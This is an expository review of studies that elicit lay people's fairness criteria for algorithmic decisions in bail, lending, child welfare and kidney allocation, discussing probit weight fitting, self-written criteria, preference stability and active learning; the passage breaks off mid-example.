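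Three parts define each criterion in the family. Circumstance, c, consists of the characteristics that should not affect a person's outcome. Desert, d, is a score for everything that can justify a better or worse outcome. Utility, u, is how much the decision helps or harms the person. The criterion requires that

F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

for every level of desert and every pair of circumstances, where F is the distribution of utility among people with that circumstance and desert. In other words, equally deserving people should have the same prospects whatever their circumstances.

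Equalized odds is a special case in which the true outcome alone determines desert and the model's prediction is the utility. With race as the circumstance, it requires that Black and white defendants who would not reoffend have the same chance of a low-risk prediction, and that Black and white defendants who would reoffend also have the same chance as each other.

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) develops this interpretation and extends it to other criteria. It defines utility as the difference between what a person receives and what they deserve.

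| Criterion | What people deserve | What people receive |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared prediction error |
| Equal predictive value | The prediction | The true outcome |

The table shows what a developer must believe to defend each criterion on these grounds. Demographic parity fits if everyone is equally deserving. Equalized odds fits if everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues doubt this when past injustice has affected the outcomes. Equal accuracy counts a mistake that helps someone the same as one that hurts someone. The mathematical conflict between equalized odds and equal predictive value then reflects a moral conflict over whether people should answer for what they actually do or for the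 risk they pose. Drunk driving laws are an example of the second view, since they punish drivers for the risk even if nobody gets hurt.

Equal predictive value needs a modified rule, because the model itself determines what people deserve. This rule compares people by their rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which what people deserve depends on their years of education, and gender is the circumstance. The women are Alice, with five years, and Anna, with three, and the men are Bob, with five, and Ben, with seven. The original rule gives Alice the same prospects as Bob, because both have five years, but the modified rule gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group. The modified rule suits someone who thinks women had fewer chances to study.

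Whether a model is fair can depend on which features affect what people deserve. Suppose a court releases 90% of the harmless defendants of each race, and in each group half are charged with misdemeanors and half with felonies. Among the white defendants, it releases 95% of those charged with misdemeanors and 85% of those charged with felonies. Among the Black defendants, it releases 85% of those charged with misdemeanors and 95% of those charged with felonies. The court treats harmless defendants equally if only the true outcome matters, but not if the charge also affects what they deserve, because Black defendants charged with misdemeanors are then released less often than equally deserving white defendants.

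### Fifty-five questions

Yaghini and colleagues recruited 90 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each of them 55 questions about hypothetical defendants based on the COMPAS data. There were three questionnaires, one for each part of the criterion:

1. Five statements asked whether it was ethically acceptable for race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge and the number of prior convictions to affect a defendant's treatment.
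2. In 25 pairwise comparisons, participants chose which of two defendants deserved a more lenient decision. They saw all five characteristics and whether each defendant would reoffend.
3. In another 25 comparisons, they also saw the algorithm's prediction for each defendant and chose who would benefit more from it.

The defendants in a pair never differed in more than two characteristics, which made the comparisons easier. Participants could answer "clearly" or "possibly" for either defendant, but could not call them equal. The researchers chose 25 comparisons per questionnaire after simulating respondents who answered exactly as their model assumes.

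That model is a probit. It gives each participant a list of weights, δ, and assumes that the chance of choosing defendant 1 over defendant 2 is

P(choose 1) = Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ describe the two defendants and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a participant cares about two features, both scored so that higher numbers favor leniency. The weight is 0.6 on having a minor charge and 0.8 on having a clean record. Defendant 1 scores one point higher on the charge and half a point lower on the record, so the differences are 1 and −0.5. The weighted difference is

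0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2,

and Φ(0.2) is about 0.58. The participant should choose defendant 1 about 58% of the time.

The fitting algorithm searches for the weights that make all 25 answers most probable. It gives a "clearly" answer more influence by doubling the difference inside Φ.

The squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, which limits how consistent a participant can appear. If someone cared only about whether the charge was a felony, the weight on that feature could be at most 1, and the model would still predict that they favor the defendant with the felony 16% of the time. The weights are therefore more useful for comparing features than for measuring how firmly people hold their views.

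### The fitted weights

The table shows the average weights. A positive weight means the characteristic makes a defendant more deserving of leniency, or makes them benefit more from the decision. The last column gives the chance that a person with the average desert weights would choose a defendant with the characteristic over an otherwise identical defendant without it.

| Characteristic | Weight for desert | Weight for utility | Chance of being chosen as more deserving |
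|---|---|---|---|
| Not white | 0.11 | 0.06 | 54% |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 | 42% |
| Under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 55% |
| Felony charge | −0.46 | −0.09 | 32% |
| One more prior conviction | −0.25 | −0.08 | 40% |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Predicted to reoffend | not shown | −0.43 | not applicable |

Yaghini and colleagues conclude that people's idea of fairness involves more than the true outcome and the prediction. Race, gender, age and criminal history all affected what participants thought defendants deserved, whereas equalized odds allows only the true outcome to matter. The charge had at least as much weight as the outcome. Some participants objected that a judge can't know who will reoffend and tried to ignore the outcome, which may have reduced its weight.

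The researchers were surprised that the charge seemed to matter more than prior convictions (one sentence in the paper accidentally swaps the two weights). But the charge can only be a felony or a misdemeanor, while a defendant can have many convictions. If the count went into the model unscaled, two extra convictions would outweigh a felony charge.

A single criterion for everyone requires combining the participants' answers. In one method, a feature counts as a circumstance if more than half of the participants say so, and the desert and utility weights are simple averages. The other method fits everyone's weights together and keeps each person's weights within a fixed distance of a shared set of weights. The results were broadly similar, except that the joint fit put much more weight on prior convictions. The researchers explain that the joint fit emphasizes points of agreement, and most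 participants agreed that a long record made a defendant less deserving.

The researchers also report that their criterion equalized utility between groups better than existing fairness methods did. But they measured utility and desert with the weights they had fitted, which favored their criterion. The comparison shows that existing methods don't satisfy the criterion inferred from participants' judgments, which is useful only if that inference is right.

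### What people say and what they choose

In the first questionnaire, most participants said that race and gender should not affect a defendant's treatment, but in the comparisons, the average participant treated non-white and female defendants as more deserving. This apparent contradiction has several possible explanations, which have different consequences for a developer.

One explanation is that different people produced the two results. A majority said race was irrelevant, but the weight is an average over all participants. If 80% of them ignored race completely and 20% gave it a weight of 0.55, the average would be 0.11 without anyone contradicting themselves. The figures for political groups suggest something like this, since race had an average weight of 0.16 among liberals and 0.01 among conservatives. Checking whether the people who called race irrelevant also used it would settle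 the matter.

Participants may also have used race only to break ties, since they had to choose someone even when the defendants were the same in every way they cared about. One participant wrote that there "wasn't much difference between the two subjects" and so leaned toward the non-white person. A linear model represents this as a positive weight on race, which implies that race could outweigh a small difference in criminal record, even though it never would for someone who used race only to break ties. The researchers repeated the experiment with a neutral option and saw no significant differences, but only 20 people took part, too few to detect an effect this small.

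Another possibility is that participants wanted to correct for bias elsewhere. Some pointed out that a biased justice system gives certain races longer records. Someone who believes this can consistently say that race shouldn't affect how courts treat people and still favor a non-white defendant over a white one with the same record. The weights of 0.11 on race and −0.25 on each conviction would mean discounting a non-white defendant's record by a little less than half a conviction. The first questionnaire couldn't capture this view because it asked only whether race may affect a decision, not whether the effect creates a disadvantage or removes one.

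Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern in an experiment about algorithms that ignore protected traits. Many people said they preferred such algorithms, but no longer insisted on them when ignoring the trait would hurt a marginalized group. The effect was about as large among computer scientists and lawyers as among the general public. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that people value ignoring protected traits as a way to protect marginalized groups rather than as an absolute principle. For example, if women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a tool that ignores gender will overestimate women's risk, and people who generally oppose using gender may want to allow it in this case.

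Some choices may reflect prejudice or stereotypes that people would reject on reflection. A fitted weight doesn't show whether choices came from these or from a considered wish to correct an injustice.

### Asking directly or inferring from choices

Asking people directly whether a feature is fair to use takes little effort, and their answers are easy to understand and challenge. People can also object to features that no researcher would have thought to vary between two defendants, especially if they can write the rules themselves, as loan applicants have done in some experiments. But people judge each feature in isolation, so they can call both the charge and the record fair to use without deciding which matters more. They may also give the answer that sounds most respectable.

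Choices force people to make those trade-offs, and they can reveal influences that people don't notice or won't admit. But the researcher has to assume a response model, and the result depends on which pairs people saw. If two features always vary together, the researcher can't tell from their choices which one mattered. Researchers in other fields often use both methods and keep the results separate. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), for instance, had people rank the features of a system for sharing their data with fairness auditors and also choose between complete versions of it. The study analyzed stated importance and the importance revealed by choices as separate measures.

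Yaghini and colleagues also use both methods, but for different parts of the same criterion. The first questionnaire asks which features may affect a decision, and the answers to this question about procedure then define the groups whose outcomes must be equal. Someone who says that race shouldn't affect decisions may want a model that never looks at race. The method would instead give this person a criterion that requires equal prospects across races at every level of desert, which a developer may only be able to meet by using race.

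The other problem is that race and gender count as both circumstance and desert. They are supposed to be irrelevant to the outcome, yet they help determine what a person deserves. The researchers avoid this conflict, apparently unintentionally, in their comparison with existing methods. There, they count a defendant as deserving if the person's desert score is above the median for people in the same circumstances, meaning the same race and gender. Adding 0.11 to the score of every non-white defendant raises the median for each non-white group by the same amount, so nobody's status changes. The weights that seemed to show people using race and gender therefore don't affect who counts as deserving in that comparison, though they would if it used absolute scores instead of ranks.

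### When choices rely on a trait that shouldn't count

A developer who finds such a conflict should first check that it exists within individuals. If the same people who reject a trait also use it, the developer can show them pairs of defendants who differ only in that trait, let them answer "no difference", and ask about any choice they still make. People who had used the trait only to break ties would stop using it, people who were correcting for an unfair record could say so, and people who had not noticed its influence could change their answers. Automatically following either the stated view or the choices would treat all three groups alike.

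Some answers should not count even if people stand by them. Yaghini and colleagues say that a simple majority should not determine the rights and freedoms of a minority, and that there must be ways to overrule opinions that violate basic rights or the law, or that reflect harmful stereotypes. They do not say who should have this power. A developer who deletes unwelcome opinions would again be choosing the criterion alone, so publishing the grounds for exclusion before anyone answers would help.

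A list of forbidden traits may also oversimplify the law. Under US law, discrimination generally means making decisions "because of" a protected trait. Xiang (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that courts should look at causes instead of checking whether the trait appears in the algorithm. A developer could then use race to cancel out its influence on the data. This approach might allow a participant's wish to discount records that result from biased policing, but it would not allow a wish to punish one race more harshly. A court could still see a fixed bonus for non-white defendants as a decision made because of race.

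If the law does exclude the trait, it is better for the developer to include it in the statistical fit and then set its weight to zero than to leave it out. Leaving out race, for example, can distort the other weights, because features correlated with race absorb part of its influence. If participants favor non-white defendants, who also have more prior convictions on average, a fit without race will make convictions look less important to participants than they are. A model can still produce unequal results without using the trait. Facebook removed some demographic inputs from a tool that finds audiences for advertisers, but *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* reports that audiences built from skewed examples were still skewed by gender, age, race and political views.

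Setting the weight to zero can also misrepresent the participants. A participant who gave prior convictions a lot of weight but made an allowance for race never agreed to give them that much weight without the allowance. The developer should explain that the law rules out the allowance and ask the participant, who may now prefer to give everyone's prior convictions less weight, to choose again.

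## Loan applicants' corrections and self-written criteria

Few people could say how heavily to penalize a lender for a gap in error rates, but anyone can object to a particular decision. Researchers have tried to train fairer lending models on such objections. They have also let people write their own fairness criteria, which shows whether the candidate criteria in other methods include what people would ask for.

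### Correcting a lender's decisions

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) asked 58 people without a background in AI to inspect a model that accepts or rejects loan applications. The model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and it used 49 features of each applicant. Participants had 20 minutes to browse 1,000 applications and judge as many as they liked. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair, and set any feature's weight to what they thought it should be. They couldn't replace a decision with their own, and they didn't see how their feedback affected the model.

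The researchers then turned the feedback into training data. They added each application that a participant had judged to the training set, using the model's decision as the correct answer if the participant called it fair and the opposite decision if the participant called it unfair. A second version used only the decisions marked unfair. A third also passed the participants' feature weights to the training software. These weights control how often XGBoost considers a feature while building the trees, so they affect the feature's influence only indirectly.

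The researchers trained one shared model on everyone's feedback at once. They also trained a personal model for each participant, restarting from scratch each time they added one of that person's judgments.

In a second study, 66 people saw 100 applications and could mark decisions only as unfair, change feature weights, or both. This time the program retrained their personal model immediately and showed them how approval and error rates now differed by gender, age and marital status. They could undo their last correction if they disliked the result.

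The table shows how the shared model changed when it learned only from decisions marked unfair. The approval ratio is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so it equals 1 under demographic parity. The odds gap is the average of the differences between groups in the two rates that equalized odds compares, so 0 is best. Consistency measures how often similar applicants get the same decision.

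| Measure | First study, before | First study, after | Second study, before | Second study, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0% | 69.9% | 69.2% |
| Consistency | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Odds gap, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
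| Odds gap, marital status | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Odds gap, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Accuracy fell slightly in both studies, and individual fairness hardly changed. Group fairness improved a little in the first study. In the second, it got worse for gender and age, although participants could watch those measures. When the researchers also used the participants' feature weights, the approval ratio fell to 0.53 for age and 0.78 for gender, both below the 0.8 that they treat as fair.

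The personal models varied widely. In the first study, about a quarter of them worsened the approval ratio for gender. When the models learned only from decisions marked unfair, almost all of them narrowed the odds gap for gender, but most widened it for marital status and age. In the second study, the odds gap for age narrowed slightly in the average personal model but widened in the shared one. Many participants had corrected the same applications, so a few cases counted many times in the shared model.

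### What a correction means

Taka and colleagues suggest that the odds gap would be a good measure of fairness for gender, because feedback in the first study improved it for the most participants. But feedback can narrow a gap that no participant had in mind. The researchers tracked five group metrics for three features under three ways of using the feedback. That makes 45 results for the shared model alone, and some could have improved by chance, which a comparison with random corrections would have helped to check. In the second study, the odds gap for gender widened in both the shared model and the average personal model.

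The feature weights suggest that many participants weren't trying to equalize outcomes across groups. In the first study, 39 people changed the weight of car ownership, more than changed any other feature, and they cut it by 63% on average. The 28 who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73%. But people who changed the weight of age raised it by 63% on average, and those who changed the weight of marital status raised it by 134%. Someone who wants age to count for more probably doesn't want equal approval rates across ages, so a developer who judges that person's feedback by its effect on parity will wrongly call it poor. Participants also greatly increased the weight of income and property, and the researchers suspect these participants were judging whether applicants could afford the loan.

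Corrections are also ambiguous because people can make the same one for different reasons. One person may call a refusal unfair because the applicant is a woman and the model seems to refuse women, and another because the applicant has a good job and would probably repay. Both corrections look the same in the training data. The researchers think that separating fairness from correctness isn't helpful here because it puts outcomes ahead of procedure. But the difference is essential for inferring a criterion, because the first person's concern should extend to other women and the second person's to other applicants with good jobs.

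In the second study, the researchers may also have applied some participants' corrections in reverse. The applications came with recorded outcomes, and the researchers say they flipped the "target value" of each application that a participant marked unfair. If this means the recorded outcome rather than the model's decision, an applicant who had repaid but whom the model refused would enter the training data as someone who had not repaid, which is the opposite of what the participant wanted. The model was wrong about 30% of the time, so this could have affected many corrections.

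### Forty-seven criteria

Luo and colleagues let people state their criteria instead. They spent about 95 minutes with each of 18 people who had no training or professional experience in AI. Each person assessed a model that uses 20 features to predict whether someone in a German dataset has good or bad credit. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. The researchers then showed them cards that explained eight existing metrics and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

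Participants wrote between one and five criteria each, 47 in total.

| Kind of criterion | Number | One participant's example |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | Among people with good credit, unskilled workers should be as likely as others to get a "good credit" prediction. |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | Changing a person's gender should never change the prediction, and men and women should get "good credit" equally often. |
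| A new outcome metric | 6 | Among people with bad credit who want a short loan, foreign workers should be as likely as others to get a "good credit" prediction. |
| A procedural rule | 18 | Credit history and savings must count, gender and age must not, and credit history must count most. |

Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, 13 applied it to features that the law doesn't protect, such as a person's job. Participants also set their own boundaries for the groups they wanted to protect. One chose people under 25 and people over 65, while researchers who use these data usually protect only the young.

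Three of the six new metrics measured how often the model wrongly rated creditworthy people as bad risks, without comparing groups. Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned features from the model. One participant banned gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

The combined criterion in the table is hard to satisfy. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have high savings, and a model approves exactly those people. Changing someone's gender never changes the decision, but the model still approves men more often. To meet both requirements without using gender, the model would have to rely less on savings, even if savings predict repayment well. All eight combined criteria joined their parts with "and", so a model had to pass every part.

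The procedural rule in the table has a different problem. It needs a definition of how much a feature counts, and the researchers used the feature's weight in the model's formula, which depends on the unit of measurement. A weight of 0.03 for each month of a loan becomes 0.36 for each year, although the model's predictions stay the same. Whether credit history "counts most" could therefore depend on whether a developer recorded the loan's length in months or years.

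### How strict the criteria are

Participants also said how far a model could depart from each criterion before they would call it unfair. Most allowed between 0% and 20%. Sixteen people set fixed limits, and two preferred several levels. One of these two would call a model fair if it met at least 80% of the conditions, partly fair from 70% to 79%, and unfair below 59%, but gave no label for the range from 59% to 69%.

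Thirteen people set priorities among their criteria. Eight required a model to meet a certain number of criteria, and two of these eight required it to meet all of them. The other five cared only whether it met the most important ones. These rules can matter as much as the criteria. A model that fails only the least important of four criteria is fair to someone who requires the top three, but unfair to someone who requires all four.

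### Does one metric suit every feature?

AI experts who test a model for bias against several groups often use the same metric for each. *I think this is fair* found that most people without AI expertise don't. Its participants used the same German credit data, chose which features a fair model shouldn't discriminate by, and picked a metric for each. The 26 people in the analysis chose about six features each, and 19 of the 20 features between them. Twenty of them used different metrics for different features. One participant wanted similar people to get similar predictions whatever their credit history, but wanted creditworthy foreign workers to be approved as often as other creditworthy people. For gender, the same participant wanted equal approval rates among people who were alike in some relevant respect.

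Nobody chose demographic parity, the criterion that best matched the answers of most of Srivastava's participants. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric, with 31 of the 128 choices. The study defined it as requiring that the prediction stay the same when only one feature of a person is changed. A model that doesn't use that feature passes automatically, so the metric comes close to a procedural rule that the model should ignore the feature. This fits the suspicion that some of Srivastava's participants just wanted algorithms to ignore race.

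The study probably understates how common procedural views are. The researchers recruited 30 people but excluded four who cared only that the model used features relevant to repaying a loan. They also left out some answers from three others who wanted certain features removed. These exclusions made sense for a study of outcomes, but the results omit at least some of the views of seven of the 30.

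Participants again set strict limits, such as an average of 6% for counterfactual fairness on age. The researchers contrast these limits with a US legal benchmark that allows a 20% difference in approval rates between groups. But the 6% limit applies to the share of people whose prediction would change if their age did, so the comparison doesn't show that participants were more than three times as strict as the law.

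In child welfare, people were more consistent across characteristics. For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight social workers or social-work students and four parents about an algorithm that flags children at high risk. They asked whether a fair algorithm should meet three criteria for each of five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants supported equalized odds in 67% of their answers, demographic parity in 43%, and leaving the characteristic out in 42%. For a given criterion, they typically gave the same answer for at least four of the five characteristics.

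This difference may come from the setting or from the questions. Answering yes or no to three criteria gives people less reason to distinguish between characteristics than choosing from eight metrics or inventing another. Each percentage is also based on only 60 answers from 12 people.

The interviews also included 14 pairs of cases, and participants had to say whether the algorithm should give one case priority. They all agreed on only one pair, where one allegation was more serious. Most wanted equal priority for children who differed only in gender or race. But when the only difference was age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five wanted to treat the two equally. Some argued that a small child is less able to report abuse.

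### Negotiating a shared criterion

A bank can't run a different model for each applicant's idea of fairness, so people may have to agree on one. *EARN Fairness* first asked 18 people to rank their three favorite metrics for a credit model. The most common first choice was conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as their job. Counterfactual fairness came next. Participants also set limits for three kinds of fairness (for groups, for combinations of groups and for individuals), and only one pair of people chose the same three limits. The study then formed three teams with deliberately varied preferences and asked each to reach a unanimous decision.

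The first team voted out unpopular metrics until its members were evenly split between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. They agreed to use the parity metric first, and counterfactual fairness when someone complained. Members of the second team all defended their original rankings, and voting failed because they would accept only a unanimous result. They settled on conditional statistical parity followed by two individual metrics, one of which only one member had asked for. Two members dominated the debate in the third team, which ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

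The teams agreed by adding metrics instead of giving any up, which postpones the conflict. Suppose a model ignores gender but approves fewer women than men among people with the same job, because the women have lower savings. The first team would prioritize correcting this difference, and the easiest way might be to use gender, which the third team's first rule would forbid. Two teams that agreed on the same two metrics could therefore want opposite changes to the model, and the exercise ended before either had to settle such a case.

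### Do people understand their choices?

Luo's participants scored an average of 89% on ten multiple-choice questions about fairness after writing their criteria. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, found much lower scores on a test made up mostly of open questions. They built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and tested it with 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed four metrics for each group of candidates. Two compared how often groups received suggestions, one measured whether similar people received the same suggestions, and one measured whether changing a characteristic such as gender would change the suggestion. Users could weight the metrics with sliders, and the dashboard combined them into a single fairness score.

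The researchers had planted biases in the data. Women had two fewer skills on average and were more likely to have a gap in their résumé. People aged 54 or over also had fewer skills, and people who didn't speak the local language were less likely to have a higher education. Participants chose a characteristic and had to name the group that did worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 named it correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". The remaining 14 were wrong, but only four named the wrong group. Most of the others were too vague.

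This is a modest result for a dashboard that displays a score for each group. People who spent more time on the task did better, but understanding the metrics didn't predict success. The median score on the understanding test was 40% before the tasks and 43% afterward. People who were familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard better, but their scores were hardly any higher. The metrics are easy to mix up. The paper itself says at one point that a high "impact ratio" indicates unfairness, but by its own definition a low one does.

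Poorly chosen weights could hide a planted bias completely. The system matched people to vacancies by their skills and didn't use gender, so if the fourth metric changes only a person's recorded gender, the suggestion stays the same. A user who gave that metric all the weight would see no bias against women, even though women lost suggestions because of their missing skills. That metric is a version of counterfactual fairness, the most popular choice in *I think this is fair*, so this mistake may be common.

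Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to people who understand the metrics better when combining opinions into a shared policy. This would reduce the influence of confident but mistaken participants, but it could also reduce the influence of people with little education, whom the system may treat worst. Explaining the metrics again and letting people revise their answers seems fairer, although it takes longer.

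Even people who understand a metric may misunderstand a question about it. When Cheng and colleagues asked about demographic parity, some participants thought the question was whether equal rates would be enough to make an algorithm fair, others whether a fair algorithm must have equal rates, and others whether someone should force the rates to be equal. One participant refused to endorse either parity criterion because making an algorithm less accurate for one group to match another "just doesn't make sense". It would be a mistake to record this answer as opposition to parity, because the participant objected to a way of achieving it and might welcome equal rates that came about without it.

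### What a single group metric leaves out

Srivastava's method could return one of four group metrics for race and gender. Only two of Luo's 47 criteria apply a single existing metric to a legally protected feature. Only one of the 18 people relied on a single existing metric, and 12 wrote at least one procedural rule. A method that returns one group metric for a protected trait can't represent most of these criteria.

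A larger candidate set would include more of what people want, but it would also require many more questions. A person choosing six of the 20 credit features and one of eight metrics for each has about 10 billion possible combinations, even before setting limits or priorities. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so finding the right combination would take at least 34 questions, even if every question were chosen perfectly and every answer were reliable. Real answers are much noisier. It makes more sense to ask people directly which features and what kind of rule they care about, and to use comparisons only for what they can't easily state, such as how much accuracy they would give up.

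### Would people hold these criteria unprompted?

Luo's results come from 18 people, 11 of them with a master's degree, who each had a researcher's help. The participants saw the eight metrics on cards before they wrote their criteria, and 23 of the 47 criteria use those metrics. Without the cards, some of these people might never have thought of comparing error rates. Luo and colleagues point out that participants described their own ideas first and that researchers presented the cards only as examples. Feedback from a pilot also suggested that the cards didn't influence people's criteria, though people can't always tell what has influenced them.

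The objection is weaker for the procedural rules, since none of the cards was about which features a model uses. However, the researchers had shown participants the model's features and how much each one counted, which may have drawn their attention to features, and the software offered a menu of rules about them. But ten of the 18 procedural rules banned a feature from the model. The menu had no option for this, so participants can't simply have picked those rules from it, and the researchers had to program them by hand.

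Agreement with the other credit studies adds less support than it seems to, because *I think this is fair* and *EARN Fairness* have the same lead author, used the same dataset and explained the same eight metrics. Taka's first study is somewhat more independent, because it used different data and didn't ask people to choose a metric. Its participants also cared about many features that the law doesn't protect, although its interface invited them to change the weight of any feature.

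A criterion that someone develops with help can be just as much their own. A bank consulting its applicants may reasonably prefer their considered views to their first reactions, but it shouldn't assume that other applicants hold the same views. To find out how much the prompts matter, researchers could have some people write criteria before seeing any metrics and others afterward. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to judge real decisions and check whether their criteria predict those judgments.

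## How sparse feedback yields the wrong criterion

A lender that asks people for a fairness criterion usually asks only once, so it can't tell whether they would give the same answers a week later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers stay the same by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. Their questions were about kidney patients, but they used pairwise comparisons and fitted weights to the answers, as many fairness researchers do.

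### The same patients, day after day

In each question, participants read about two patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. In the first study, the patients could differ in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second study, they could differ in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

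Participants answered 60 questions a day for up to ten days. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients every day in the first study and twice a day in the second, changing the order of the patients and features to make the repeats harder to notice. Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and the researchers expected the other three to divide people. They analyzed only participants who answered at least 300 questions, which was 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

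On the obvious pairs, people made the same choice about 99% of the time. On the three divisive pairs in the second study, they departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated pair. In the first study, only one pair really divided people, and they departed from their usual choice on it 10% of the time. This measure slightly understates inconsistency, since someone who flipped a coin 20 times would depart from their more frequent choice only about 41% of the time.

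Close choices seem to explain the changes better than rushing does. The closer two patients scored under a person's own fitted weights, the more often that person's answer changed. On one pair, people also took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

Laidlaw and Russell showed that close calls provide the most information about people's weights. People are also most likely to change their answers on close calls, which makes their criterion harder to infer.

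Boerstler's team also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they did the same for a simulated respondent who always followed a fixed order of priorities, such as waiting time first and dependents second.

| Models fitted to | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
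| Different people, all sessions | 75% | 73% |
| The same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| The fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

These figures are for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Linear models agreed slightly more often, but the order of the rows was the same.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the gap between the last two rows that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but someone with constant weights who made mistakes on close calls would also produce models that disagree. A simulated respondent who made mistakes at a realistic rate would have been a better comparison.

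The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. This comparison makes people look less consistent than they are, because the models in the second row used answers from only one session and were therefore less precise than those in the first row, which used all of a person's answers.

### When clever questions stop helping

Srivastava's team needed fewer questions because they used active learning, which chooses each question based on the earlier answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to test how this approach performs when people don't judge as the method assumes. The simulated respondents answered between 5 and 50 questions, comparing people described by 3 to 15 features. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the features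 to the answers and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons.

They tried two ways of choosing questions. One selected the pair closest to a tie under the weights fitted so far. The other, a Bayesian method, selected the question expected to reveal the most about the respondent's preferences. The table compares both with choosing questions at random.

| Simulated respondent | Choosing questions helped | It didn't help |
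|---|---|---|
| Changes weights partway through | Bayesian method with five features | Ten features and a late change |
| Follows if-then rules | Bayesian method with many features, slightly | Few features |
| Weighs some features in combination | Few combinations | Many combinations |
| Uses features the program can't see | Few hidden features | Many hidden features |
| Slips at random, mostly on close calls | Bayesian method, even with frequent slips | The other method, with frequent slips |
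| Uses slightly different weights each time | Almost never | Almost any amount of variation |

With stable respondents, both methods beat random questions. They did worst when a respondent with ten features switched to unrelated weights after 20 or 30 questions. After the switch, they were no better than random questions and sometimes worse, because they still chose questions based on answers that no longer applied. When respondents used a very different kind of rule, all the methods, including random questions, tended to do about equally badly.

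In the last two rows, active learning still saves questions when people have a settled criterion and sometimes make mistakes, but it saves almost none when the criterion itself varies. It therefore matters whether Boerstler's participants made mistakes or changed their weights. The simulations didn't include EC², the algorithm that chose questions for Srivastava's participants, so they don't show how well it would perform under these conditions. But with only twenty questions, an algorithm has little chance to recover if the first ten answers are misleading.

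### Too few answers

Suppose a loan applicant cares about two gaps between groups, one in approval rates and one in wrongful refusals. The applicant puts weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. The applicant chooses a model with a 5-point refusal gap over one with a 10-point approval gap, so w must be above 1/3. The applicant also chooses a model with a 5-point approval gap over one with a 10-point refusal gap, so w must be below 2/3.

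Every value in between fits both answers perfectly. At one end of the range, a point of the refusal gap is twice as bad as a point of the approval gap, and at the other end it is half as bad. A program that reports the midpoint, 0.5, will appear to have found that the applicant cares equally about both gaps.

Boerstler's experiment shows that this is a practical problem. The simulated respondent applied one fixed rule without error, and each model was fitted to 60 answers, three times as many as Srivastava asked for. Models fitted to different sets of answers still disagreed about more than a tenth of all pairs.

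More answers help only if they can tell the remaining candidates apart. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) gives the basic condition that any two candidates must imply different answers to at least one question. Here, a choice between two 10-point gaps would cut the range in half, while repeating the first question would add nothing. But Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited decisions can't identify a judge's priorities exactly if all we know is that the decisions are close to the best ones for those priorities.

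### Features that move together

Suppose a researcher shows someone 20 pairs of defendants, and in 18 of them the defendant with the longer record also faces the more serious charge. If the respondent cares only about the record, their answers to those 18 pairs will fit a concern about the charge equally well. Only the other two pairs can show which feature the respondent cares about. If the respondent goes against their real view 14% of the time, as people did on the hardest kidney pairs, there is a 26% chance that at least one of those two answers will point to the charge.

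If the two features varied together in all 20 pairs, every way of dividing the credit between them would fit equally well, and the split would depend on the software's default. A program that penalizes large weights would typically give each feature half the credit. That split would look like a finding about the respondent, although it came from the choice of program. Something similar probably produced the two opposing groups among the 837 people who compared hiring models.

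### A criterion outside the candidate set

Suppose a method can return only demographic parity or equal false-negative rates, and assumes that people follow their criterion 80% of the time. It asks someone 20 questions on which the two criteria disagree. This person holds neither criterion and wants the model to ignore race, but their answers happen to match demographic parity on 12 of the 20 questions.

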